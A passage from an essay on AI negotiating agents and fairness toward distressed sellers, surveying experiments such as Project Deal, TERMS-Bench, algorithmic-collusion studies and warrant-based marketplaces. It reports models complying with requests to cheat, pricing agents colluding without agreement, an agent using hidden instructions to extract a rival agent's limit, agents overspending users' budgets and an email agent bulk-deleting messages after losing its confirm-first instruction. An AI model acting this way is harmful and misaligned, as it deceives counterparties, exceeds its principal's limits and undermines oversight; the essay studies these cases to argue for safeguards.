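Human assistants and language models differed more in how often they obeyed. The humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models complied with about 95% of such requests in the die game and about 60% in a second game about reporting income for tax. The models tested, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are now old, and current models may refuse more often.

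The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting the die, added to the end of each user's instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity were less effective. By analogy, a bargaining agent probably needs a specific ban on false statements about the goods, rival offers and its principal's circumstances. Some developers have broad honesty rules for their models, but this result suggests these may not be enough. Providers that add a ban may also lose customers. In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose an agent by its record preferred the dishonest ones.

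### Feigned distress

Feigning need is worse than bluffing about a limit. People have no convention of disregarding pleas for help, and a false plea harms others besides the person who hears it. Each seller who invents an eviction makes buyers less willing to believe the next seller, who may really be facing one. A performance is different if the other side could not mistake it for the truth, as when someone in Project Deal, an experiment in which AI agents traded for real people, had his agent play a cowboy down on his luck.

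AI agents may be easy to fool. In *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023), a language model selling a used car tended to believe whatever buyers told it. One buyer got a price well below the model's lower limit by claiming he would use the car in a country where it was worthless. Newer models seem less gullible, but the less-informed agents in the 2026 study still scored slightly on the trusting side of neutral on the researchers' scale.

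Suppose a provider's agents pay an extra £1,500 to every seller who says she is in distress, and three pleas in four are false. For every four pleas, buyers pay an extra £6,000, and only £1,500 of it reaches a seller who is really in distress.

A few liars are enough to produce that result. If one seller in a hundred is in distress, as assumed earlier, and 3% of the other 99 pretend to be, about three pleas will be false for every true one.

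| Untroubled sellers who lie | False pleas per true one | Cost per genuine seller helped | Average cost per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | £1,500 | £15 |
| 3% | 3 | £6,000 | £60 |
| 5% | 5 | £8,900 | £89 |
| 85% | 84 | £128,000 | £1,277 |

The last two rows use the cheating rates from the die game, for people who reported their own rolls and for people who set the dial. These rates are not forecasts, because inventing an eviction is a more serious lie than adding a few cents to a score, and the reward here is far larger. But they show why it matters if sellers begin to use agents too. An agent trained to get the best price may learn that mentioning an eviction works, even when a person might be too ashamed to invent one.

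Economists call a message *cheap talk* when it is free to send, non-binding and impossible to check. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing, such as when a seller says which day suits her for collection. The buyer learns little when every seller would gain by making the same claim. If all hundred sellers claimed to be in distress, the agent would learn nothing from it.

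### Checking the plea, or making it unnecessary

The agent could ask for proof, such as the bailiffs' letter. If a reliable check costs £10, checking four pleas and paying the one genuine seller costs £1,540, compared with £6,000 for paying all four. The checks would also discourage lying.

The harm to the seller's privacy is greater. The letter shows her address and how much she owes, and she would be sending it to software that works for the buyer and belongs to a company with interests of its own. The agent would also learn almost exactly how desperate she is. Some genuine sellers would refuse to send it, or would have nothing in writing, and the agent would then treat them like the liars. A debt adviser or the marketplace could check the letter instead and tell the agent only "yes" or "no", preferably after the two sides had agreed a provisional price.

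The agent often doesn't need to know whether the plea is true. The £6,000 figure assumes that the agent pays £1,500 on top of what the seller would have got anyway, so a liar whose real alternative is the dealer would get £9,000 instead of £7,500. If the agent instead responds to distress by restoring the ordinary price, a seller who really has only the pawnbroker's offer gets £7,500 instead of £6,000. A liar also gets £7,500, but she would have got that without lying. The £6,500 floor discussed earlier works in the same way, because it is below what a liar could get by keeping quiet.

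This protection is weaker when the agent bargains hard with everyone. If the agent takes 90% of the surplus, it pays £6,300 in the ordinary version, and a liar gains £200 from the floor or £1,200 from a promise of £7,500. The protection also doesn't settle who should authorise the payment.

The risk of faked distress is therefore a good reason not to pay a premium to anyone who asks for one, but it is a weak argument against a rule that forbids profiting from need. The agent can also offer help that is of little use to a liar, such as leaving its offer open overnight. It mainly has to decide whether to believe a seller when the ordinary price would not be enough, for example if she needs £8,500 to keep her home. The agent can then reasonably ask her for proof and ask the buyer whether he wants to pay more.

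## Unequal agents, and whether hard bargaining pays

An agent that never lies or profits from distress can still outbargain a weaker one. Suppose the seller in the ordinary version of the van sale also uses an agent, but hers is a small free model and the buyer's is one of the best available. Two equally capable agents would probably settle near £7,500. The seller's agent opens low, concedes quickly and sells for £6,500, so the better agent saves the buyer about £1,000.

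### Fair skill or unfair advantage?

When humans bargain, most people accept that the more experienced side often gets a better deal. A buyer who has spent twenty years around vans will pay less than a novice, and few would call that unfair, since the seller could have done some research, brought a friend who haggles well, or sold to a dealer.

Gaining from a seller's need differs from gaining from greater skill because need lowers the minimum price she would accept, and an opponent's skill does not. Without that need, a better bargainer can push her at most £1,500 below the ordinary midpoint, because the dealer will still pay her £6,000. When she is in distress, she loses that £1,500 even to an equally skilled bargainer, and a better one could take up to £3,000 more. She could also close a skill gap by getting a better agent, but no agent can delay the bailiffs.

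The dealer's offer protects her only if her agent walks away when it should. If it sells the van for £5,500, it has malfunctioned rather than been outbargained, and the buyer's agent may well be able to detect this. A human seller made a similar mistake in the English case *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939). He quoted a price for hare skins by the pound when he meant by the piece, which made them about two-thirds cheaper. The court would not let the buyer hold him to it, because the buyer must have known it was a mistake. Hiding instructions in messages to make the other agent reveal its limit is also more like reading someone's private notes than bargaining skilfully.

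An agent that does none of this and simply bargains better is a harder case. On Wertheimer's account, the £6,500 price could still be unfair if it is well below the competitive price. Software also weakens the usual reasons for tolerating a skill gap. The experienced buyer earned his advantage and uses it on one seller at a time, whereas a provider can rent the same advantage to a hundred thousand buyers. A seller who haggles in person can often tell when she is outmatched and stop to get advice, but if her agent does the talking, she may see only the price.

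### Project Deal

The best evidence on whether people notice comes from *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026), a market that Anthropic set up among its staff in December 2025. The 69 participants each received a $100 budget and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office's messaging system without consulting them.

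Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | Statistically significant? |
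|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more | Yes |
| Price a seller got for the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price a buyer paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | About 7 percentage points higher | Not quite |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | About 0.2 higher | No |
| Fairness of a deal, from 1 to 7 (4 is even) | 4.05 against 4.06 | Essentially equal |

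The average price was about $20, so the weaker model cost people roughly 12% to 13% of the price of a typical item. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Not all of Opus's advantage came at someone else's expense. A better price for one side is a worse price for the other, but an extra deal normally benefits both. (Some of the extra deals may have been for things a Haiku user would otherwise have bought.)

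Anthropic concluded that people with the less capable model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on prices. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and when they ranked the results, 17 put their Opus market higher and 11 their Haiku market. That split could easily be chance, but the group is too small to rule out a real preference. Even if 70% of people preferred what Opus got them, a test on 28 people would miss it almost half the time. The average fairness rating can also hide complaints, because the scale runs from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, and complaints in opposite directions cancel out.

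Still, these people had an unusually good chance to notice, because the survey showed them what they would have bought and sold in all four markets. An ordinary user sees only one result and has nothing to compare it with.

The participants were coworkers who had volunteered and were spending the company's money on things like ping-pong balls. Both models came from Anthropic, which sells them and has an interest in showing that the better one is worth having. None of the sellers was known to be in any trouble, so the experiment shows how a skill gap between agents affects comfortable people with little at stake.

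### Bigger purchases and newer models

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested bargaining over more expensive goods. Nine models, including GPT-3.5, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, haggled over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses, with each model playing both buyer and seller against every other. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost.

The baseline paired two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong bargainer. A weaker model paid 1% to 2% more when it replaced the buyer, and sold for 7% to 14% less when it replaced the seller. The seller's figures measure the fall in sale price, though Zhu and colleagues call it lost profit, and the proportion of profit lost would be larger. On a £7,500 van, a buyer with a weak agent would lose up to about £160 of his £1,500 gain, while a seller with a weak agent would lose between £520 and £1,060 of hers. These are only rough guides,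 because the average sale in the comparison was about $1.4 million, so houses must have dominated it.

Weak agents also broke their users' limits. The buyer's agent's rate of overspending its budget ranged from 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives the example of a user who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs $1,000. His agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900.

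All the breaches happened to users whose budgets were below the retail price. This is worrying because people with little money are the least able to absorb an extra $400, but the experiment's design partly explains it. An agent with a budget at or above the retail price can hardly overspend, and the researchers set some budgets below the seller's cost to see whether agents would walk away. Budgets were also low only relative to the product's price, so a low budget doesn't mean the user was poor.

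Users with generous budgets also lost money because their agents tended to accept the first price within the limit. Some agents revealed the limit and then paid more than the retail price. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. A van buyer might therefore do better by telling his agent that his limit is £8,000 when it is really £9,000, though he would risk losing a van he would have bought for £8,500.

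Most of those models are now obsolete. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) tested 13 models, most of them recent, on a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Every model faced the same simulated counterparty and had to guess its reservation price and urgency. When a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% of the surplus and GPT-4o-mini captured 19%.

GPT-4o-mini is an old model that the researchers included for comparison. The other twelve captured between 52% and 69% of the surplus, a gap of about £500 on the van's £3,000. Nearly all of them closed a deal almost every time one was possible, so their users would have had little reason to suspect a problem. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached agreement in 99.9% of those cases but captured the smallest share of the twelve.

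The best-known companies didn't always have the best bargainers. Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, captured 64% of the surplus, slightly more than GPT-5.5 at 61%. So a seller with little money could still have a good agent, provided she knows which one to choose. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents could give everyone something similar to the brokers and lawyers who have mostly worked for the wealthy. They accept that unequal agents could create a new kind of inequality, but leave open whether it would be worse than the existing kinds.

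### Does consideration cost the principal anything?

If bargaining hard brought no benefit, a buyer would lose nothing by having a considerate agent, and much of the conflict between his interests and the seller's would disappear. Project Deal gives some support to the idea that hard bargaining brings no benefit. Some employees had told their agents to be friendly and others to "negotiate hard and lowball". Buyers who asked for aggression did not pay significantly less. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and no significant effect remained once Anthropic adjusted for that.

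This doesn't show that hard bargaining never gets better deals. People chose their own instructions, and Claude may have softened the aggressive ones. Anthropic itself points to a conflicting study by Imas, Lee and Misra. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarises that study as finding that outcomes varied more when people wrote instructions for agents than when they negotiated for themselves, which suggests that the instructions mattered. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* also reports that language models concede too much and are vulnerable to pressure.

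A much larger experiment measured how an agent's manner affects its results. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write instructions for a negotiating agent and set the agents against each other in about 120,000 negotiations. Some were over the price of a chair, others over a tenancy or a job, where the two sides could trade concessions on several terms. A language model scored each set of instructions for *warmth* (friendliness and empathy) and *dominance* (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests).

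Warm agents reached agreement more often but got less out of each agreement. In the tenancy and job negotiations they still gained more overall, because they ended up with nothing less frequently. Dominant agents got more from each deal but somewhat reduced the total value the two sides created, and they were no more likely to reach a deal.

The agent that claimed the most value used hidden instructions to extract the other side's position, then used that information to press them. It ranked in the bottom 4% of the competition for counterparty satisfaction. Another agent, which prepared thoroughly before each negotiation and guarded its own plans, claimed almost as much value and left its counterparties among the most satisfied. So a good result for the principal doesn't always require treating the other side badly.

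All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiation was a single encounter. The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways. A later version of the study, with more than 180,000 negotiations, has appeared in a scientific journal, according to MIT Sloan.

### Why the results may not carry over to distress

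An agent can speak warmly while it exploits someone. The competition measured how pleased counterparties were, but not whether they had a decent alternative. The counterparties were also programs with nothing at stake, though their ratings correlated moderately with those of people who negotiated against the same agents.

The reason warm agents did well is a further problem. They gained by avoiding failed negotiations, and a seller in distress is much less likely to let a negotiation fail. Suppose a hard bargainer pays £500 less than a considerate one in the ordinary version and loses more sales, but in the distress version pays £1,000 less and loses no more sales than the considerate one does:

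| Buyer's agent | Ordinary version | Distress version |
|---|---|---|
| Considerate | 90% chance of gaining £1,500, worth £1,350 | 95% chance of gaining £3,000, worth £2,850 |
| Hard | 60% chance of gaining £2,000, worth £1,200 | 95% chance of gaining £4,000, worth £3,800 |

Considerate bargaining pays for itself in the ordinary version and costs the buyer £950 in the distress version. The percentages are invented, but the pattern should hold whenever need stops people from walking away.

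Research on human negotiators suggests the same. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites a study by Sinaceur and Tiedens in which expressing anger won concessions only when the other party had poor alternatives. It also cites evidence that leaving someone satisfied predicts better results in the next negotiation with them. This gives a firm a selfish reason to treat its regular suppliers well, but the reason is weaker for a van buyer, who will probably never meet the seller again.

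Some models may be unable to exploit the other side's need because they barely respond to it. One scenario in *LLM Rationalis?* gave a house buyer a growing family, a spouse who wanted to move at once and no other sellers. Some models, such as GPT-4o-mini, settled at much the same price whether or not one side was under such pressure. More capable models will probably respond to it more. One of TERMS-Bench's three test conditions puts the counterparty in more of a hurry, partly to test how well agents exploit time pressure.

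A provider therefore can't rely on self-interest to protect distressed sellers, even if such sellers are so rare that the £950 averages less than £10 per purchase.

### Remedies for unequal agents

Jiaxin Pei, a co-author of *The Automated but Risky Game*, told Stanford HAI that firms should be more transparent about their use of AI, possibly under a policy that requires it. A seller choosing an agent would benefit from knowing how much of the surplus it usually captures and how often it breaks its limit, since she can learn little from the model's name.

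She should get this information before she chooses, but the buyer's agent shouldn't, because an agent that knows it faces a weak opponent can press harder. Published scores would also reward the wrong thing if they resembled those in TERMS-Bench, where every extra pound taken from an urgent counterparty counts as better performance. A fairer score would leave out gains from time pressure.

A minimum standard of representation would protect people who never read the scores. Pattison and colleagues mention baseline services as a remedy others have proposed. The most basic requirement, that an agent not agree to a loss, seems achievable. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had models of different strengths negotiate supply contracts. One side accepted a loss in 22.4% of deals with the weakest models, 0.6% with mid-range models and none with the best. For a weak model, blocking code like that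 in Liu's tests could also prevent such losses.

This would prevent sales at £5,500 without doing much about sales at £6,500. Giving every agent the going rate sounds like an obvious next step, but it may not narrow the gap. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests with real price histories from Amazon, the stronger models tended to gain and the weaker ones to lose. (The range of possible prices also became much wider, which may explain the weaker models' trouble.)

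Pattison and colleagues also mention certifying agents so that each deals only with others of similar ability and the surplus is divided evenly. This would suit a large market in identical goods. In the van sale, it could prevent the seller from reaching the one buyer who values her van at £9,000, and both would lose the whole surplus.

The remaining option is restraint by the stronger agent. That agent owes its principal a good price, so it need not give up what it wins through patience and preparation, just as the experienced van buyer need not haggle badly. But it should not use hidden instructions or exploit an obvious malfunction. If the seller's agent accepts £5,500 when any dealer would pay £6,000, the buyer's agent could ask it to confirm the price with the seller before completing the sale. The buyer might then lose the bargain, but only if the seller had not meant to offer that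 price.

Asking for confirmation has another advantage when both sides use agents. A loyal agent keeps its principal's weaknesses confidential, so the seller's agent won't mention the bailiffs, and the buyer's agent may never see the trigger condition. An oddly low price may be the only sign of distress the buyer's agent sees.

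## Where market norms fail among many agents

A seller who dislikes one buyer's offer can usually try another buyer. Market norms depend on people having a real alternative to a hard bargainer. AI agents can weaken that alternative even if no single agent behaves badly. When most buyers use the same few models, a seller may contact ten buyers and get nearly the same answer from each.

### Ten buyers who decide alike

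Suppose ten buyers want the distressed seller's van, and each has a 20% chance of offering a fair price. If they decide independently, she has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one fair offer. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same decision for each of them, her chance is 20%, and contacting more than one of them wastes part of her two days.

Suppose each seller has one van and gets offers from ten buyers' agents. On average, two of the ten offers are fair, whether the agents decide independently or share a model. A seller needs only one fair offer, and far more sellers get one when the agents decide independently. A shared model makes ten fair offers to one seller in five and none to the rest. It may also fail the same people repeatedly. If it doesn't recognise "the funeral is on Friday" as a sign of distress, it will miss the sign in all ten conversations.

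Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared the mistakes of ten agents built on one model over 50 questions. The mistakes overlapped so much that the ten agents had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent agents, and the group did no better than a single agent. If fair offers overlapped as much, the seller's chance would be roughly 27%. This estimate is crude because agents that make the same forecasts might still differ over prices.

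Using several providers may not add much variety. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated trading in a single asset and found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated a job market and found that somewhat more applicants got no interviews when firms all used one company's models, or all used the latest models, than when they chose models at random. So if every buyer upgrades to the best bargainer available, sellers may face agents that behave similarly even if the agents come from different companies.

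Philosophers have debated whether this is unfair in hiring, where one algorithm can shut a person out of every firm that uses it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) sets out Kathleen Creel's argument from contractualism, the view that a system is wrong if someone it affects could reasonably reject it. She argues that people shut out everywhere could reasonably reject a shared algorithm, provided a feasible and cheap alternative would shut out fewer people, not just different ones.

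A provider in the van market has two easy alternatives. It could make its agents decide independently, which would raise the seller's chance of getting a fair offer to 89%. Or, if it controls all ten agents, it could correct the model they share. A mistake in that model affects every agent, so one correction would lead all ten to make a fair offer.

A marketplace could check for the problem by adapting a method from a study of hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) compares how often all the firms a person applies to reject her with how often those firms would all reject if each judged a different, randomly chosen applicant. A marketplace could compare how often all ten buyers make a seller poor offers with how often they would all make poor offers if each dealt with a different seller. A large gap, after allowing for the condition of the vans, would suggest that the agents are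 failing the same people.

### Need that the buyer's agent never sees

When the seller also has an agent, the duty of confidentiality prevents that agent from telling the buyer's agent about her distress. This often helps her, since a buyer's agent that doesn't know about the pawnbroker will usually offer more.

Concealment works less well if her own agent's bargaining reveals her weak position. If it concedes quickly because she can't wait, the buyer's agent detects a weak opponent and presses harder. Her need then lowers the price without giving the buyer's agent a reason to stop. Concealment also fails her if the ordinary price isn't enough for her to keep her home, or if she most needs payment today.

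She would be better off if her need could count in her favour without becoming a bargaining weapon. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, discuss a general tool called *information design*, in which a mediator that knows more than the parties commits in advance to what it will reveal to each of them. In the van sale, it could build on the idea of letting the marketplace check a seller's plea:

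1. The seller lets her agent tell the marketplace, but not the buyer, that she is in distress, and the marketplace checks her proof.
2. The two agents agree a provisional price without using this information.
3. If the price is below £6,500, the marketplace tells the buyer's agent that the minimum for this van is £6,500.
4. The buyer's agent may accept or withdraw, but it may not come back with a lower offer, and its provider may not keep the notice for use in later deals.

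A buyer who receives a notice can guess that the seller is in distress. The marketplace could make that guess less reliable by also setting a minimum in some sales where nobody is in distress. If one seller in a hundred is in distress and buyers get the same notice in 5% of other sales, only about one notice in six involves a seller in distress. The extra notices would do little harm, since most ordinary prices are above £6,500 anyway.

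Alternatively, the marketplace could say nothing to the buyer and top up the seller's price from a £5 levy on every sale, much as a provider could with a £5 fee. But buyers' agents would soon learn that someone else makes up the shortfall. If they pushed the price down to £3,200, the levy would have to rise to £33, and other buyers would be subsidising the lower price.

### High prices that nobody agreed on

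Heath's approach to business ethics forbids traders from colluding. But AI agents can produce much the same result as collusion without making an agreement, exchanging messages or being instructed to do so.

The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit, and was told to maximise long-run profit. The agents couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't mention collusion or reveal that the rival was a computer.

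Prices settled above the competitive level, the price at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. Small changes in the wording of the instructions made a large difference. Agents that were warned not to undermine profitability set higher prices than agents that were told undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. The warned agents' profits were close to those of a monopolist who owned both firms.

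The agents wrote down plans between rounds, and some of the plans mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether such plans affected the agents' behaviour, Fish and colleagues reset the experiment to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The paper's August 2026 revision reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

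Later studies suggest that the effect is real but varies considerably. Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). With the profitability wording, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs but above the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the undercutting wording, the average price was below the competitive level.

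The number of competitors also affects collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found prices 22% above the competitive level with two patient agents and 36% above it with three, but only 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a language model with an older kind of learning algorithm prevented lasting coordination. Mixing language models from different vendors is less reliable. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that it does not in itself reduce collusion and that a single participant can set the price level for a whole market.

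All of these experiments concern sellers who post prices repeatedly. The dealers who provide the van seller's outside option also trade repeatedly, since they buy vans every week, unlike a private buyer who wants just one. Suppose the dealers' agents learn not to outbid one another, and the trade price drops from £6,000 to £5,000. The midpoint in the ordinary version then falls from £7,500 to £7,000. The private buyer saves £500 because of coordination he took no part in, much as he benefits from the dealers' prejudice in the injustice version. His agent could not correct this by checking a trade price guide, since the guide would show £5,000.

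Garra also tested three remedies. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Charging the firms for the expected cost of damages brought prices close to that level. Adding a firm that priced at random worked best. The experiments were small and used one model, but they suggest that instructions to behave well are less effective than changing what agents can earn or whom they compete with. Inspecting the instructions isn't enough to detect the problem either. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that the way firms deploy their agents also affects whether high prices last.

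### Speed and second thoughts

Two agents can agree on a price and pay in seconds, before either principal knows there is anything to reconsider. When people bargain for themselves, they may have time to change their minds. A man who has haggled a seller down to £3,200 still has to drive to her house, where he might notice the packing boxes or the children and offer her more. She might sleep badly and call him in the morning to cancel.

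In *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce*, Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues (2026) argue that delegation makes choices that were once visible, deliberate and reversible more opaque and harder to audit. Errors can also spread faster than anyone can respond. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading algorithms with similar rules synchronized and briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. A van market moves more slowly, but a faulty update could still lower offers to thousands of sellers in an afternoon.

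Volume causes trouble even when every agent works properly. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, which have become so easy to send that many firms report getting several times as many as before. Together, applicants overload the market even though each is acting sensibly. Buyers' agents could do the same to van sellers by sending each of them dozens of low offers to see who accepts, and a seller would then need an agent just to answer her messages.

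Having a person review every sale is unrealistic. At five minutes a sale, a provider whose agents handle a hundred thousand sales would need more than 8,000 hours of staff time. Pausing a sale for review only when a trigger condition is met, such as signs that the seller is in distress, is practical. If one seller in a hundred is in distress, reviewing those sales would take about 83 hours, plus time for false alarms.

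The pause needs to be in the payment system, not just the agent's instructions. Stewart Gloster and colleagues describe how Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an agent managing her email to confirm before acting. Her inbox was so large that the agent lost track of the instruction and started deleting emails in bulk. A payment system that holds the money until the next morning will do so even if the agent forgets its instructions.

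### What an agent owes another agent

When the seller uses an agent, the buyer's agent exchanges messages only with software, but its obligations are to the seller, because her home is at stake and her agent has no ends of its own in the sense used here. A useful test is whether the person behind the agent would have a complaint.

This test allows some things that would be objectionable face to face. An opening offer of £3,100 might humiliate the seller if she read it, but it insults nobody if only her agent sees it. The buyer's agent can be curt, repeat itself or send its final offer at three in the morning. It still must not lie about a recall or plant hidden instructions that make her agent reveal its limit, because she bears the consequences. She may have a stronger complaint than if she had been tricked in person, since she had no chance to notice.

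Sometimes the other agent represents no one, as with the rival that ran out of stock in Andon Labs' simulation. Taking advantage of a simulated trader harms nobody. But an agent often can't be sure whether it is in a test, and a wrong guess does far more harm if the seller is real. It should therefore assume that the other agent represents a person unless it has good evidence otherwise.

Whether AI systems could have interests of their own is a separate, unresolved question. If some did, others might owe them certain kinds of treatment directly, but that would not settle the price of the van, because the money goes to the seller.

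### The cost of showing restraint alone

Even a principal who would like all agents to behave better may not want his own to go first. Suppose two firms regularly trade vans with each other, taking turns to buy and sell, with a surplus of £3,000 each time. Each firm chooses either a restrained agent or one that presses every advantage. Two restrained agents always agree and split the surplus evenly. When a pressing agent negotiates with a restrained one, they fail to agree 10% of the time, and otherwise the pressing agent gets £2,300 of the surplus. Two pressing agents fail to agree 40% of the time, and otherwise split the surplus evenly. The table shows what each firm gains on average, with firm A's figure first.

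| | Firm B's agent is restrained | Firm B's agent presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A's agent is restrained** | £1,500, £1,500 | £630, £2,070 |
| **Firm A's agent presses** | £2,070, £630 | £900, £900 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Firm A gains more by pressing, whether B is restrained (£2,070 against £1,500) or presses too (£900 against £630). The same is true for B. So both press and gain £900 each, although each would have gained £1,500 if both had been restrained.

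These figures are invented, and the dilemma depends on how often pressing loses a deal. If a restrained agent walked away more than about 35% of the time when pressed, pressing it would gain less than £1,500, and two restrained firms would have no reason to change. Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents gained by reaching more agreements, which suggests that this can happen. A restrained agent should therefore be willing to walk away from a bad deal.

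Many current agents are much easier to pressure than the table assumes. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) had models divide 100 points with an opponent. Each side needed 30 points to break even, leaving a surplus of 40. Before any optimisation, the opponent gained about 20 points, or half the surplus. The researchers then repeatedly varied the opponent's instructions and kept the versions that earned the most. The opponent came to use probing, anchoring and deceptive commitments without being told to.

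Its average gain rose to 39 against GPT-5.2 and to between 42 and 65 against five other models. A gain above 40 exceeds the whole surplus, so those five models accepted deals at a loss to their side. But most of the tactics stopped working when Wang and colleagues turned the failures into short rules and added them to the models' instructions. A principal can protect himself this way without having his own agent use the same tactics.

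The dilemma takes a different form when the seller is in distress, because buyers who push for low prices then harm the sellers rather than each other. But a buyer may one day be a distressed seller himself. Suppose each principal has a 1% chance of buying from someone in distress and a 1% chance of being a distressed seller. If a price floor raises the price from £3,200 to £6,500, it costs him £33 on average as a buyer and brings him £33 on average as a seller. If money matters five times as much to him in an emergency, the £33 he receives is worth as much to him as £165 would be at other times.

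A floor that everyone observes is then worth £132 to him. He would do even better if everyone else's agents observed it while his own paid £3,200, since he would get the £165 without paying the £33. If he alone observed it, he would lose £33. So everyone has reason to want the rule but no selfish reason to follow it alone.

### Mediators

Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that a mediator, such as a marketplace, should influence which agents people deploy. In their main example, two parties bargain over a contract. Each chooses an expensive or a cheap model, and one party can also use a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes bargaining more efficient but gives that party more power.

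If each party acts in its own interest, both choose cheap models and player 2 uses the tool. Each gains 3.90, for a total of 7.80. Both would have done better with expensive models and no tool, at 3.91 and 4.23, for a total of 8.14. If the mediator bans the tool, they still choose cheap models, but the total rises to 8.47. Player 1 gets 4.62 and player 2 gets 3.85, 0.05 less than without the ban. Player 1 gains enough from the ban to compensate player 2 easily.

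Madmon and Tennenholtz chose these payoffs to illustrate the idea and did not test it on real agents. They also accept that some markets correct themselves and that a badly designed intervention can do harm. In the van example, a ban on price tools could easily backfire, because a seller who has looked at only three listings needs such a tool most.

A mediator can also use payments. In the table above, a firm gains at most £570 by switching to a pressing agent. If the marketplace charged slightly more than that for pressing, restraint would be the better choice whatever the other firm did, and nobody would have to pay the charge. But the marketplace would have to recognise pressing, and people disagree about where firm bargaining ends. It could enforce the £6,500 floor more easily, because it would only need to know the price and whether the seller has shown that she is in distress.

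Madmon and Tennenholtz also discuss a mediator that privately recommends an action to each party. This works well when both sides mainly need to coordinate, for example on a format for their agents' messages. It wouldn't solve the restraint dilemma, because a firm that gains by pressing no matter what its rival does has no reason to follow advice to hold back.

### Enforceable warrants

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested a way to make honesty pay. In their TruthMarketTwin simulation, GPT-4o agents bought and sold goods at fixed prices, and only the seller knew an item's quality before the sale. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality item, but $6 by passing off a low-quality item as high-quality. In one version of the market, buyers' only protection against this deception was ratings from earlier buyers.

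The other version added *warrants*, deposits that sellers could stake on their claims. The deposit for a claim of high quality was $8. A buyer who received something worse could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit, turning the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. By these figures, lying about a warranted item pays less than honesty once buyers challenge more than a quarter of the lies.

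| Average over five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' net benefit | 776 | 1,485 |
| Completed sales | 357 | 462 |

Both sides did better with warrants, but the effect was weaker under some kinds of pressure. When Lei and colleagues told sellers they were in a price war, there were 8.0 counterfeit sales with warrants and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. Sellers in this test could also message one another, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

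Warrants work for claims that someone can check later, such as whether the van's gearbox works. They don't work for judging whether a price divided the surplus fairly. But a provider could stake a deposit on a promise that its agents will never pay less than £6,500 to a seller with proven distress. Breaking the promise would gain the buyer £3,300, so if only a quarter of the victims complained, the deposit would have to exceed £13,200 to deter it. People dealing with bailiffs may not complain, so the marketplace should check such sales automatically.

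### The design of the marketplace

The rules for finding and comparing offers also affect how well competition protects people. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study this. Customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

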